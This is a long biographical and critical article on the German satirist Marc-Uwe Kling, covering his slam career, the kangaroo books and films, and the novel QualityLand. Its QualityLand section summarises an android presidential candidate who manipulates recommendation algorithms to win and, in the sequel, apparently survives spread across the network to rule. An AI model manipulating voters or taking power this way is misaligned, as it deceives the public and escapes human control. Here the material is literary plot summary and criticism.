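# Marc-Uwe Kling: from Berlin poetry slams to QualityLand and after

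## How did Kling become a stage performer in Berlin?

Marc-Uwe Kling (born in Stuttgart in 1982) is a German author, songwriter and performer of Kabarett, the German stage tradition of political satire in monologues, sketches and songs. In Germany he is famous for comic stories about a communist kangaroo, which have had millions of readers according to visitBerlin, the city's tourism website. Readers abroad mostly know him for *QualityLand* (2017), a satirical novel about a country run by algorithms. It has been translated into 24 languages, according to visitBerlin, and HBG Academic's *Marc-Uwe Kling*, an author page from his American publisher, puts international sales at more than half a million copies. SF Encyclopedia's *Kling, Marc-Uwe* (2022), an entry in an English-language reference work on science fiction, describes him as a singer-songwriter and cabaret performer first and an author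 second, active from around 2003. He published no book of his own for the next six years and made his name by reading, singing and telling jokes to small audiences.

### Arrival in Berlin

Kling learned piano and guitar as a child and moved to Berlin at 20, according to *Marc-Uwe Kling*, a biography on the German film database filmportal.de. He studied philosophy and theatre at the Freie Universität. In 2003, within two years of arriving, he began performing on Berlin's comedy stages, and he appeared as a guest at theatres and poetry slams around the country.

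Kling could become a stage performer as a student with no publisher because Berlin had stages that took beginners. The most important events in his early career were poetry slams, Lesebühnen and Kabarett evenings, and he was soon performing at all three during the same period.

### The poetry slam

In a poetry slam, authors perform their own texts within a time limit, and the audience, or a jury drawn from it, scores them. Diakoniewerk Duisburg's *Poetry Slam* (2023), a short guide from a church welfare organisation, lists the few other rules. In principle anyone may enter, but performers may not sing their texts or use costumes or props. Applause or points decide the winner, who receives a symbolic prize.

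The American Marc Smith started the poetry slam in Chicago in 1986 because he was bored by poetry readings, where the poets sat at a table and had hardly any contact with the audience. Berlin had its first slam in 1993 or 1994, at about the same time as London, Stockholm and Amsterdam. By 2008, more than 70 towns in Germany, Austria and Switzerland had German-language slams, according to *Poetry Slam und Poetry Clip* (2008), an article in the teachers' magazine *Praxis Deutsch*. When Kling began, the Berlin scene was about ten years old, and a young performer could already travel from slam to slam.

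At a German-language championship about ten years after Kling's own wins, each performer had five and a half minutes and the audience alone chose the winner, according to *Burkhard deutscher Poetry Slam Meister ab 2018 Südtiroler dabei* on the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. That is enough time for perhaps 700 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Listeners hear each text once and vote within minutes, so a joke earns points only if they understand it immediately. Slam texts need not be funny, and *Praxis Deutsch* mentions sad, political and nonsensical ones, in verse or prose. But comedy has a practical advantage, since performers can tell from the laughter, line by line, whether the text is working.

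Böttcher and Hogekamp included Kling's "Wir (100 Worte)" ("We (100 words)") in their anthology of German slam texts. If the number gives the length, the piece takes less than a minute to speak. It appears in a chapter called "Wörterschlussverkauf" ("clearance sale of words"), next to Böttcher's "Fünffacher Wortwert" ("fivefold word score"), whose title uses the language of Scrabble.

lit.COLOGNE's festival biography, *About Marc-Uwe Kling*, describes him as someone who "sings songs and tells stories". Poetry slams banned singing, so he had to win with the spoken text alone.

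Kling also organised and hosted the Kreuzberg Slam, named after the Berlin district, on the first Tuesday of the month at a club called the Kato and later at the Lido. On the first Wednesday he hosted the slam at the student cultural centre in Potsdam, just outside Berlin. A host introduces the performers, explains the scoring and fills the gaps between texts, so these evenings gave Kling regular stage time that did not depend on winning. They also let him see which texts audiences rewarded.

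### The Lesebühne and the Lesedüne

A Lesebühne ("reading stage") is a regular evening at which a fixed group of authors reads new, mostly comic texts, without a contest. Rota (2014), in *Lesebühne Ost*, a scholarly article on the Berlin scene, describes self-organised groups of authors who formed their own literary subculture, which had flourished in the east of the city since the second half of the 1990s. They found a room, set a day and read, without needing a publisher or an invitation from a theatre.

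The Brauseboys, a long-running Berlin group, show how such an evening works. *Die Brauseboys-Lesebühne!* (2026), a listing on the city's website, names five permanent authors who meet every Thursday with different guests each week. They offer songs and "satirische Miniaturen", very short satirical pieces. visitBerlin's *The live podcast on the Brotfabrik stage* describes another such evening in 2002, around the time Kling moved to the city. A group called the Surfpoeten read in a mouldy basement in central Mitte, and people smoked and danced between the texts. It was "a reading like a punk concert", and one listener went home wanting to write short, funny pieces and read them aloud too.

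Much of what works at a slam also works at a Lesebühne. The texts are short, the audience hears them only once, and dancers and smokers will not sit through a slow opening. But a slam performer can take one good text to twenty towns, while Lesebühne writers face many of the same people at the next date and need something new each time. That schedule is hard on a writer, but it also lets them bring a character back, because part of the audience will remember the last episode. Kling's kangaroo is one such recurring character.

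Kling co-founded his own Lesebühne, the Lesedüne, whose name swaps *Bühne* (stage) for its rhyme *Düne* (dune). According to filmportal.de's biography, he founded it in 2005 with Kolja Reichert, Maik Martschinkowsky and Sebastian Lehmann. Other accounts give 2004. The year remains uncertain, though filmportal.de's account is more detailed. On either date, Kling was in his early twenties and had been performing for only a year or two.

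The same biography describes the group's speciality as "system-critical humor". In English, the phrase can mean humour that criticises the political and economic order or humour that the order cannot do without. The group played on the second meaning in 2012, when the four founders and Julius Fischer, who had joined them, published an anthology subtitled *Systemrelevanter Humor*, "systemically important humour". German politicians used *systemrelevant* in the 2008 financial crisis for banks that the state could not allow to fail. The subtitle mocks both the banks and the comedians by applying the word to five people reading comic stories in a club.

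The anthology's main title, *Über Wachen und Schlafen* ("On Waking and Sleeping"), is a pun. Spoken aloud, the first two words sound like *überwachen*, to keep under surveillance, so the whole phrase echoes *Überwachen und Strafen*, the German title of *Discipline and Punish*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault's study of prisons and social control. A second anthology, *Über Arbeiten und Fertigsein*, followed in 2015, without Reichert. Its title makes a similar pun on the word for overwork, and its subtitle includes the phrase "really existing humour", a play on "really existing socialism", which the East German state called itself. The first book had five authors and the second had four, so nobody can credit Kling alone with these jokes, but they suggest that the writers he worked with were left-wing, well read and fond of puns.

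The Lesedüne, which began as a student project, was still running in 2025. Mood Events' *LESEDÜNE*, an event listing, describes it as Berlin's largest Lesebühne and places it on the second Monday of every month at SO36, a Kreuzberg club with a long history of punk concerts. Kling stayed with the show after he became a bestselling author. Siegessäule's *Lesedüne* (2025), a notice in a Berlin queer magazine, lists him as a performer on 14 July 2025 with Fischer and the satirist Sarah Bosetti, and advertises new stories and music.

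### Kabarett and the first solo programme

Kabarett is older than either of these forms. It came to Germany from Paris, where Rodolphe Salis opened the Chat Noir in 1881, and Berlin's first venue, the Überbrettl, opened in 1901. By the mid-1920s Kabarett was known for political satire and gallows humour, the latter a German addition to the French model. Performers play to a small room and may use songs, costumes and props, all of which a slam forbids. But a solo artist has to hold the audience for a whole evening, without another author taking over after five minutes.

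From 2005 to 2008, Kling toured with a solo programme called *Wenn alle Stricke reißen, kann man sich nicht mal mehr aufhängen* ("If all the ropes snap, you can't even hang yourself any more"). The label WortArt released it in 2008 as his first album.

The title is itself one of his early texts, a single sentence typical of his style. "Wenn alle Stricke reißen" (literally "if all ropes snap") is an everyday German idiom for "if all else fails", so a German audience no longer thinks of ropes and expects advice about a last resort. The second half makes the ropes real again, and once they have snapped, one can't even hang oneself. Kling holds the verb *aufhängen*, to hang up or hang, until the end of the sentence, where German grammar puts it, so the meaning changes on the last word and the audience can laugh at once. The joke needs no props and no knowledge of current politics. It is also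 literally gallows humour, which suits a Kabarett programme. Most of the joke is lost in English, because no English idiom for the last resort involves rope.

Kling was building up a stock of tried five-minute texts and songs, which gave him much of what a solo evening requires. He worked on different kinds of stage during the same period. The tour began in the year that filmportal.de gives for the founding of the Lesedüne, a year before he won his first national slam title. From 2007 he was also a regular guest at the Mehringhof-Theater in Kreuzberg, according to visitBerlin.

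### Championships and prizes, 2006 and 2007

Slam performers from across the German-speaking area meet once a year for a tournament that lasts several days and fills many venues in one city, with separate contests for individuals and teams. Kling won the individual contest in Munich in 2006 and won it again in 2007. Festival and publishers' biographies often call him a two-time German champion, although Austrians and Swiss also compete for the title. The tournament has since grown large, and the one that stol.it covered had more than 300 poets and an audience of 10,000.

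In the same two years he won several prizes for Kabarett and Kleinkunst (*Kleinkunst*, "small art", is the German umbrella term for small-stage entertainment). In 2006 he won first prize at the Bielefeld Kabarett competition, the Kleinkunstvogel in the Austrian city of Graz and the Kabarett Kaktus in Munich. In 2007 he won the golden Koggenzieher in Rostock, on the Baltic coast, the "Foal of Lower Saxony" and the silver Stuttgarter Besen ("broom") in Stuttgart, where he was born. Some of these prizes are for newcomers, and the Besen is expressly for the next generation of Kabarett artists. They are modest compared with the national awards he received later. Still, judges in half a dozen cities had recognised him at 24 or 25 as a Kabarett artist, a role that required more than five good minutes of material.

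Kling was still labelled a slam poet. On 23 March 2007 he won the fifth Kabarett prize in Rottweil, a town in his home state of Baden-Württemberg. The trophy was a gilded Rottweiler. Two days later the literary website literaturcafe.de reported the win under the headline *Ein Slammer gewinnt Kabarett-Preis in Rottweil* (2007), "A slammer wins Kabarett prize in Rottweil", with a summary that called the statuette hideous and kitschy. By then Kling had been touring with a solo programme for about two years and had won three Kabarett prizes the previous season, yet the headline used "slammer" instead of his name. At least on that website, slam and Kabarett still counted as separate worlds, and it was news when someone from one won a prize in the other.

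Other slam poets were also moving into cabaret. Like Kling, Volker Strübing wrote short satirical texts for reading aloud. He won the individual slam championship in 2005, the year before Kling's first title, and in 2008 he came third in the competition for the Stuttgarter Besen, a cabaret prize.

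## How did a radio series about a kangaroo make him a bestselling author?

At the beginning of 2008, while Kling was still touring with his first solo programme, he started a comedy series on Fritz, the youth station of Berlin and Brandenburg's public broadcaster RBB. Each weekly episode of *Neues vom Känguru* ("News from the Kangaroo") was a short story about a Berlin Kabarett artist and the communist kangaroo who lives in his flat. The series was also available as a podcast. As at a Lesebühne, the same people came back each time and wanted something new, but radio also reached people who would never have gone to a club in Kreuzberg.

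Ullstein published the stories as a paperback, *Die Känguru-Chroniken* ("The Kangaroo Chronicles"), in 2009. Its subtitle, *Ansichten eines vorlauten Beuteltiers* ("Views of a Cheeky Marsupial"), plays on Heinrich Böll's novel *Ansichten eines Clowns*. The book has 81 chapters in 272 pages, so chapters average just over three pages and take perhaps five minutes each to read aloud, about as long as a slam text.

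Most chapters make sense on their own, but the book also let Kling build up running jokes. For example, the narrator keeps his books in fuzzy socks so that they don't slide off his crooked shelf. In a later chapter he pulls a book out of a sock and nobody remarks on it. People who have read the earlier chapters get the joke, which would puzzle someone who had tuned in for a single radio episode.

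### The pancake episode

The first story shows how Kling's comedy works. The narrator, Marc-Uwe, opens his door to a kangaroo that has just moved in across the hall. It wants to make pancakes but has forgotten to buy eggs, so it asks to borrow some. He hands them over and shuts the door. The bell rings again, and now the kangaroo needs salt, milk, flour, oil and a pan. It has no stove either, so Marc-Uwe invites it into his kitchen. Soon it moves in with him without asking. It won't pay rent or look for a job, explaining, "I'm a Communist. Got something against that?"

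Each request is only slightly bigger than the one before, so Marc-Uwe never finds a point at which he could reasonably say no. Having lent eggs, he can hardly refuse salt, and by the end the kangaroo has the whole kitchen. In Marxist terms, Marc-Uwe owned the raw materials and the means of production (the pan and the stove), and the kangaroo owned nothing. Under capitalism, the kangaroo would have to work for him. Instead, it expropriates him on a small scale by ringing his doorbell and asking for things. Readers who find this outrageous have to decide where sharing ends and theft begins, so the joke makes them think about private property without a lecture.

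The series also makes fun of the kangaroo, whose opposition to capitalism doesn't remove the need to pay rent. In *Die Känguru-Chroniken*, a film review for the Berlin cinema magazine INDIEKINO, Ohms describes a flatmate who is vague about "mine" and "yours" but eats all the chocolates himself and leaves the cooking to others. In other chapters, despite his politics, the kangaroo even saddles Marc-Uwe with ringtone subscriptions he never wanted.

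Kling gave the narrator his own first name, profession and home state of Baden-Württemberg, and gave the Marxist arguments to the kangaroo. The kangaroo wins most of their debates, often by cheating, so neither character is a reliable guide to what Kling thinks. This lets him present a radical position without softening it and make fun of the character who holds it in the same scene.

### Dialogue, misquotation and clubs

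Most of the stories are conversations between two characters. Galaxus' retail page for a later volume, *Die Känguru-Rebellion (Die Känguru-Werke 5)*, reproduces a typical exchange. The kangaroo announces that it is rebelling and asks whether Marc-Uwe is too. "If I'm allowed to," he says, and the kangaroo tells him that rebels don't ask for permission. This is close to an old quip, usually attributed to Lenin, that German revolutionaries would buy platform tickets before storming a railway station. Marc-Uwe agrees with the kangaroo's politics here, as he often does, but lacks the nerve to act on them.

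The kangaroo is bold but achieves little. It says that it fought for the Viet Cong and came to East Germany after the war with its mother, a contract worker. It later turns out that the kangaroo was a baby during the war and only waved from the pouch at the last American helicopter. It is writing a great work of social theory, *Opportunism and Repression*, but never finishes it, though some of Kling's chapters end with excerpts. Toleranzräume's *Das Känguru*, a profile of the character, calls it "excruciatingly lazy" and notes that its freeloading often gets in the way of its plans to overthrow capitalism.

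Kling also likes to open a chapter with a quotation, as more serious authors do, but he attributes it to the wrong person. In *Das Känguru-Manifest* he does this with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. A famous name makes readers respect a sentence before they have thought about it, but when the name is wrong they have to look at the sentence again.

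In 2012 he turned the device into *Der falsche Kalender* ("The Wrong Calendar"), which has a misattributed quotation for every day of the year. The calendar has reached its 13th edition, and Voland & Quist's page for the 2016 English e-book, *The Kangaroo Chronicles*, advertises it as the first to offer 365 days of weekend.

One of the best jokes about nationalism is the name of an organisation the kangaroo founds, Jüdisch-Bolschewistische Weltverschwörung e.V. Kling takes the phrase "Jewish-Bolshevik world conspiracy" word for word from Nazi propaganda, which claimed that Jews and communists were plotting together to rule the world. He then makes the myth ridiculous by adding "e.V.", short for *eingetragener Verein* ("registered association"), the usual legal form for German sports clubs and choirs. A secret conspiracy would hardly enter itself in a public register. The association's aims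 include bread for all and a ban on music television.

Two brothers of Turkish descent are named Friedrich-Wilhelm and Otto-Von, after Prussian kings and Otto von Bismarck. Friedrich-Wilhelm explains that their parents were a little too eager to integrate. German politicians often demand that immigrants adapt, and these parents went further than most Germans would.

Kling has named Monty Python and the American comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* as his models for humour. The kangaroo clearly owes something to Calvin's tiger, which talks and argues when the two are alone but looks like a stuffed toy to everyone else. Marc-Uwe's psychiatrist likewise takes the kangaroo for a hallucination, until Marc-Uwe brings it to an appointment and the psychiatrist has a nervous breakdown.

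### From sketches to a long plot

*Das Känguru-Manifest* ("The Kangaroo Manifesto", 2011) has a continuous plot. A new Ministry for Productivity wants more people in work and starts to sort immigrants into productive and unproductive. A right-wing populist party led by the twins Jörg and Jörn Dwigs is behind the policy. Jörg, a judge who has rejected every asylum case before him, is a reference to the Austrian politician Jörg Haider. Jörn is a bank director and has written a book called *Ich bin ja kein Rassist, aber* ("I'm not a racist, but"). He probably reminded German readers in 2011 of Thilo Sarrazin, who was on the board of the central bank in 2010 when he published a bestseller against Muslim immigration.

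The kangaroo responds by founding the Asoziales Netzwerk ("Antisocial Network"), a resistance group that carries out "anti-terror attacks". Its members break into the ministry and smash the servers that hold the immigrant database, but the policy goes ahead. The authorities classify the kangaroo as unproductive and deport it. Its refusal to get a job was a joke about an annoying flatmate in the first book, but now the state uses it against the kangaroo, and the reader has to take the kangaroo's side.

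In *Die Känguru-Offenbarung* ("The Kangaroo Revelation", 2014), the longest volume at 400 pages, the kangaroo comes back illegally and in disguise. Marc-Uwe and the kangaroo hunt for the penguin, a frozen-food salesman who moved in across the hall at the end of the first book. The kangaroo blames the penguin for a capitalist plot to make the world worse. Halfway through, Marc-Uwe's editor asks for more grandeur, and the search goes abroad, to New York, Caracas and a factory in Ho Chi Minh City. The kangaroo concludes that thousands of penguins want to turn the world into an airport. Berliners had reason to laugh at that in 2014, because their new airport was two years overdue. The later chapters depend so much on one another that few would work as separate radio episodes.

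*Die Känguru-Apokryphen* ("The Kangaroo Apocrypha", 2018) returns to separate stories, with 30 in 208 pages, mostly out of order. Some retell earlier episodes from the kangaroo's point of view. The titles of the series refer to both scripture and communism, with the Chronicles and Revelation named after books of the Bible and the Manifesto after Marx and Engels's.

### Why the recordings mattered

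Kling reads the audiobooks himself, and he recorded *Die Känguru-Chroniken* and *Die Känguru-Offenbarung* unabridged in front of an audience. The stories suit audio unusually well. They are dialogues, and a listener can hear who is talking, while on the page Kling has to keep adding "I say" and "says the kangaroo". He had also spent years at slams learning how long to wait before a punchline, and a live recording keeps that timing and the laughter. Some jokes need print, such as the footnotes in which the characters comment on each other's lines and on other footnotes.

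By 2018 the audiobook of the first volume had won seven gold awards for sales, and the second and third had each gone double platinum. The fourth came out that October and went gold before the year ended. In December 2019 the book-trade magazine *Börsenblatt* reported that *Die Känguru-Chroniken* had passed the million mark. The figure seems to be for the audiobook and probably came from its publisher, Hörbuch Hamburg.

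filmportal.de's biography, *Marc-Uwe Kling*, gives a total of "several million copies" for the whole series in paperback and audio. It gives no date and doesn't separate recordings from books, but the awards show that the audiobooks were themselves bestsellers.

The prizes also went mainly to Kling as a performer, and none of the four below was for a printed book. In 2010 the radio series won the Deutscher Radiopreis, the German radio prize, for best comedy, which Kling shared with the production team at Fritz. He received the Bayerischer Kabarettpreis for rising stars in 2011 and the Deutscher Kleinkunstpreis, a national award for small-stage artists, in 2012. The live recording of *Die Känguru-Chroniken* won the Deutscher Hörbuchpreis, the German audiobook prize, in 2013.

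The kangaroo series was less successful abroad. Publishers brought out the first volume in English, French, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Korean, but the English version was an e-book from a German publisher, priced at 4.99 euros. Kling also read a two-hour selection in English for an audiobook. Much of the humour depends on East German history, German politics and wordplay, which probably made the series harder to export.

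### Is the satire too harmless?

Reviewers mostly liked the books. In the weekly *Die Zeit* in March 2014, Elisabeth von Thadden found nearly all of modern social philosophy in the kangaroo. She wrote that it wants political participation like Jürgen Habermas, whines for recognition like Axel Honneth and seeks justice like John Rawls. The list is partly a joke, but she took the books seriously as criticism of society.

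*Titanic*, Germany's best-known satirical magazine, disagreed a month later. Its reviewer thought Kling mainly wanted to make one joke after another without hurting anyone, and called the politics in his books harmless and largely senseless. The reviewer added that only someone with a childlike mind could get excited about them.

*Titanic* has a point about the villains. Few of Kling's readers are likely to vote for a man like Jörn Dwigs, so they can laugh at him comfortably. The complaint is less fair to the jokes about the two flatmates, because many of the readers presumably resemble Marc-Uwe, who shares the kangaroo's opinions and does very little about them. Voland & Quist made a similar objection, describing Kling's business model as writing books that "fiercely criticize capitalism and sell incredibly well". By 2019 fans could also buy several kangaroo games.

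### The films and the comic strip

The film *Die Känguru-Chroniken*, directed by Dani Levy from Kling's screenplay, opened in cinemas on 5 March 2020. Dimitrij Schaad plays Marc-Uwe, the character named after Kling, and Kling voices the kangaroo, as he had in a decade of recordings.

A feature film also needed more of a story than the first book has. The film makes Jörg Dwigs a property developer as well as a populist politician, and he wants to build a tower in honour of patriotism beside Görlitzer Park in Kreuzberg. The flatmates and their neighbours organise to save the park, and he later reveals that he plans to demolish the flatmates' building too. The plot joins two of the series' themes, since the same man makes money from the neighbourhood and stirs up nationalism. Ohms thought the relaxed plot held the rapid gags together and predicted the film would become a Berlin classic.

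Beta Cinema's *The Kangaroo Chronicles*, a page from the film's international sales agent, collects quotations from the German press. A sales agent picks only praise, so the page can't show how critics received the film overall, but some of the praise came from the right. The conservative *Frankfurter Allgemeine* enjoyed an "anti-capitalist and anti-nationalist comedy", and the right-leaning tabloid *Bild* liked its satirical look at politics "without any annoying pathos". *Bild*'s approval of a film with a communist hero makes *Titanic*'s charge of harmlessness look stronger.

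German cinemas closed because of the pandemic less than two weeks after the premiere, and the film took about 5 million dollars at the box office. It won a special prize at the Bavarian Film Awards in 2021. The effects studio won a German Film Award for the computer-animated kangaroo, according to Trixter's *Die Känguru-Chroniken (The Kangaroo Chronicles) (2020)*.

In November 2020 Kling and the cartoonist Bernd Kissel started a kangaroo comic strip on the news site Zeit Online. Comic-Salon's *QualityLand 2.0, Känguru-Comics und der ganze Rest* (2022), a festival listing, describes it as "(almost) daily". It had reached episode 367 by 16 March 2022, or about five strips a week. Kling was back to short episodes on a fixed schedule, as on the radio, but more often. In episode 367 the kangaroo still has a "crystal clear opinion on everything" but is no longer quite so sure that its opinions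 are true. The first collection came out that spring, and in June Kling and Kissel presented it at the festival, where Kling read and Kissel drew live.

Kling directed the second film, *Die Känguru-Verschwörung* ("The Kangaroo Conspiracy", August 2022), according to Comic-Salon's author note, *Marc-Uwe Kling*. In it, the flatmates try to convince a woman called Lisbeth Schlabotnik that not every injustice is a conspiracy, although the kangaroo's own theory about the penguins had turned out to be correct in *Die Känguru-Offenbarung*. That plot worked as a parody of thrillers in 2014, but it looked different after two years of pandemic, when conspiracy theories had brought thousands of Germans onto the streets. Riecks Filmkritiken, a small review site, preferred the sequel's greater variety of ideas and techniques, and thought nobody could miss its "massive criticism" of conspiracy thinking.

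## What is QualityLand about, and what does it say about algorithms and AI?

Kling wrote the science-fiction novel *QualityLand* between the third and fourth kangaroo books. Ullstein published it on 22 September 2017, according to Schweitzer Online's bookseller record. In a six-minute video dated the day before, Kling holds a press conference and calls the book a "lustige Dystopie", a funny dystopia. After two minutes the camera turns to the reporters, who are robots and household appliances. In *Die dystopische Heiterkeit von Marc-Uwe Klings multimedialem QualityLand*, a scholarly article on the novel and its sequel, Rassidakis (2024) finds the moment funny at first and then eerie, because viewers had no reason to doubt that the reporters were human.

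In a note on the *QualityLand* page of his website, Marc-Uwe Kling says the novel "revolves a lot around personalization and its absurdities". Personalisation means that software uses data about each person to choose what that person sees. In *Questions & Answers*, Kling asks why the machines in the story become more human while the people become more like machines. The subject probably suited a novel better than another set of short stories, because a shop's bad recommendation is a small nuisance, while a novel can show a whole country where the same method also governs work, love and elections.

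### A country with a new image

QualityLand is a near-future country that closely resembles Germany. After the third "crisis of the century" within ten years, the government turns to Big Business Consulting (BBC), which recommends a new name for the country. The old name "only inspired die-hard nationalists with minimal buying power" (quoted from the novel in Goodman, 2023, *QualityLand*). The new one looks good after "made in". Schools have replaced history, which the government found depressing, with lessons about the future, so a mention of the Second World War only reminds people of *Hitler, the Musical*.

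Citizens also get new surnames. Boys take their father's occupation and girls their mother's, so the hero is called Peter Jobless. The authorities think a country full of Müllers, Schneiders and Wagners will put off high-tech investors. But those names mean miller, tailor and cartwright, so the reform revives a medieval custom. The new surnames also reveal which class a person was born into.

Every citizen of QualityLand has a level from 1 to 100, which helps determine the jobs and partners they can have, according to Publishers Weekly's *Qualityland*. Anyone below 10 is officially "Useless". In bpb's *Social Scoring*, a podcast episode from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), the media scholar Michael Seemann points out that real societies have many separate scores rather than one central number. These include credit ratings, insurers' risk scores and the hidden scores that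 social networks keep on their users. He gives the example of the credit report that Berlin landlords ask for, which applicants hand over voluntarily, though those who refuse don't get a flat.

QualityPartner, the matchmaking service, uses the levels too. While Peter's girlfriend, Sandra Admin, is talking to him, she gets a message that a better partner at a higher level is available. She smiles at him and selects OK. The service offers to tell Peter it is over, then suggests that she give him 30 credit points to help him find someone new, which makes her feel a little better. Each step is a polite question with one easy answer, so Sandra never has to decide to end the relationship. Seemann found the scene frighteningly realistic.

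Other services work in the same way. Self-driving cars know where their passengers want to go, and an in-ear assistant called the "earworm" makes choices for its wearer. Peter has named his Nobody, so "Nobody talks to him" and "Nobody makes decisions for him" each have two meanings. People identify themselves by kissing a screen because hackers have stolen the database of faces and fingerprints, Rebecca Cook explains in *Surprise in the Post*, a review for the *Literary Review*. They also pay by kissing it, and when Peter kisses his girlfriend he feels that he has just bought something.

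TheShop, the dominant online retailer, sends people goods before they order them, because it supposedly knows what they want better than they do.

Kling's citizens give up their privacy and independence voluntarily, without the police state of George Orwell's *1984* or the drug that keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Rassidakis regards this as the book's disturbing novelty. Each citizen's news feed contains only what that person already believes, although no censor withholds information.

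### The parcel that Peter can't return

Peter runs a scrap-metal press inherited from his grandfather. He wanted to be a therapist for machines, but the law counts therapy as repair, which is illegal because it would hurt TheShop's sales. People bring him defective machines to destroy, and he secretly keeps them. Salon Futura's *QualityLand* (2021) lists among them a combat robot with post-traumatic stress disorder and a tablet computer that has read too much Marx and Lenin. Peter lives with this communist tablet much as the narrator of the kangaroo stories lives with a communist kangaroo.

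One day a drone brings him a pink dolphin-shaped vibrator. He doesn't want it and tries to send it back. TheShop refuses, because taking it back would mean admitting that its algorithm can be wrong about what people want.

Kiki, a hacker who becomes his ally and lover, explains that the system has probably confused him with someone else. According to BookBrowse's review, errors in his profile have also helped push his level into single figures.

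Suppose a profile wrongly lists Peter as a dolphin lover. TheShop sends him dolphin products, his news feed fills with dolphin stories and QualityPartner looks for women who like dolphins. He can only choose from what he is offered, so sooner or later he opens a dolphin story. The system records this as evidence that he likes dolphins and offers him more. After a few years the profile may be right, because he has had little chance to become interested in anything else.

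An outside correction could break the loop, but Kiki says none will come because "corrections cost money" and the companies care about errors only when they reduce profits. Her example is a man who doesn't get a job because someone with the same name once urinated in his boss's swimming pool. Nobody tells him the reason, so he can't complain about it to anyone.

Peter's parcel is so absurd that he can see at once that something is wrong. A job advertisement that never reached him would do far more harm, and he would never know about it. Seemann describes a real version of this problem in learning software, which chooses each pupil's next exercise and never shows the pupil what it has left out.

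TheShop lacks a real retailer's incentive to fix such mistakes, because its annoyed customers can't shop elsewhere. The old man, a nameless recluse whom Peter meets through Kiki, recalls that in 1995 people expected the internet to break the power of big companies, since a small online shop could reach the whole world. He says it instead produced the most powerful monopolies in history, and he blames the network effect: a service becomes more useful as more people join, so the largest one keeps growing and its rivals shrink.

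Peter sets off to complain to Henryk Engineer, the head of TheShop, with Kiki, several of his machines and a driverless car that has no sense of direction. By then he objects to more than the vibrator. He argues that the same algorithms put people on "opinion islands", where racists meet only other racists and conclude that everyone writes hate posts. He fails to return the parcel. He goes public and becomes a national issue, but he is soon using the system's services again and his social standing rises. Rassidakis, following the literary scholar Joscha Klüppel, reads this rise as a victory for the system, because Peter is treated better under rules that stay the same.

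### An android runs for president

The second plot is an election. QualityLand's president is dying, and the governing party nominates John of Us, an android who looks like Bill Pullman, the actor who played the American president in *Independence Day*. His opponent is Conrad Cook, a xenophobic television chef whose face is on half the food TheShop sells. Rassidakis recognises Donald Trump in Cook, who even has a "Cook Tower".

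John expects to win because he can calculate which policies would help society most. He relies on what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called "the unforced force of the better argument". In a debate he explains that nationalism gives lonely people the illusion of community and veils social injustice. Cook replies that this is a lie and that he will ban veils anyway. Elsewhere Cook concedes that John may have the better arguments, but insists that he himself is right.

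John calculates that wealth should be redistributed, so his rich backers begin to regret choosing him. The poor would benefit, but they ignore politics and ask their digital assistants whom to vote for. John can't lie, which is a handicap in a campaign, but he can manipulate the algorithms to his advantage. He wins, but an assassin destroys him before he can carry out his programme.

Critics disagree about Kling's view of John. According to SF Encyclopedia, the election is unlikely to change anything for the better. Rassidakis notes that John and his campaign manager, Aisha, are sympathetic characters, and concludes that the novels nudge readers towards the idea that an intelligent machine would govern better than a human or a god.

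The novel supports Rassidakis up to a point, since nearly every human politician in it is vain, corrupt or incompetent. But John is benevolent only because Kling wrote him that way, and the voters can't check whether he is. He also gains influence through the same opaque systems that trap Peter. If he miscalculated what people needed, they could end up like Peter, arguing with a machine that is supposed to know best.

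### Does the novel discuss superintelligence?

In a scene from QualityLand that opens the bpb podcast's episode on AI, the old man explains weak AI, strong AI and superintelligence to Peter. In the usual definitions, weak AI handles particular tasks, strong AI matches human intelligence in general, and a superintelligence far exceeds it. The podcast's host, Jöran Muuß-Merholz, describes the old man as something between a hacker and a prophet or conspiracy theorist, and asks whether his account is conspiracy theory or reality. Kling gives most of the technical warnings to a character readers have reason to distrust, much as he had a kangaroo that steals chocolates argue for Marxism.

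Another passage, which appears on Whichbook's *QualityLand* page, is about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, the First Law forbids robots to harm humans, and the Second makes them obey humans unless an order would break the First. QualityLand has dropped the First Law because robots that can kill are too practical. The Second Law therefore has no exception, and "a human" now means the robot's owner. Under these rules, a robot can be dangerous without a will of its own, because it will do whatever its owner orders.

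The sequel's plot takes up superintelligence. Its ending suggests that John has survived as an AI without a body, spread across the network. A cult already worships him as the "E-ssiah" and preaches that machines will soon surpass humans and change the world beyond recognition, an event known as the singularity. Kling parodies the believers, but they may be right about John's return. Rassidakis observes that, unlike in much science fiction, no war between humans and machines follows. John would simply be in charge, and so powerful that he would not need to manipulate anyone.

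### The two editions and the sequel

Kling also applied personalisation to the book. Ullstein sold it in a light and a dark edition, and readers chose which to buy. The chapters are identical, but the news items, advertisements and recommendations between the chapters differ. A link at the end leads to the other edition's inserts. Rassidakis reads the two editions as showing that a news feed can make a person optimistic or pessimistic about the same world.

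One insert advertises classic novels rewritten to suit each customer. *Pride and Prejudice* gets more sex, and Franz Kafka's *The Trial* becomes a thriller in which the accused man shoots his way through the system and proves his innocence. In Kafka's novel he never learns the charge, so the rewrite removes what makes the book resemble Peter's situation. This was a joke about the future in 2017, but chatbots can now rewrite novels on request.

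*QualityLand 2.0* followed in 2020. Peter is finally allowed to work as a machine therapist and treats household appliances with relationship problems, according to a summary from TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology. Kiki looks into her own past and attracts a remote-controlled killer, and a trillionaire wants to be president. Every month is the hottest on record, and Sandra thinks climate change came out of nowhere and that people would surely have acted if someone had warned them.

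The sequel also deals more with memory. One service replaces former partners with the current one in old photographs, and another writes people's diaries for them. Citizens with a high enough level can have their misdeeds deleted from the media. Instead of giving the usual author's biography, the blurb describes "Marc-Uwe Kling" as the code name of an AI built by the Americans.

In the same year the first volume of a graphic novel came out, with drawings by Zachary Tallent.

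### Prizes, translation and the missing HBO series

*QualityLand* won the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis in 2018, and Kling received the Jonathan Swift Prize for satire and humour in 2021. Jamie Lee Searle's English translation appeared in Britain and the United States in 2020. Salon Futura praised her for keeping just enough German references to preserve the setting. Translations into other languages include Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Lithuanian.

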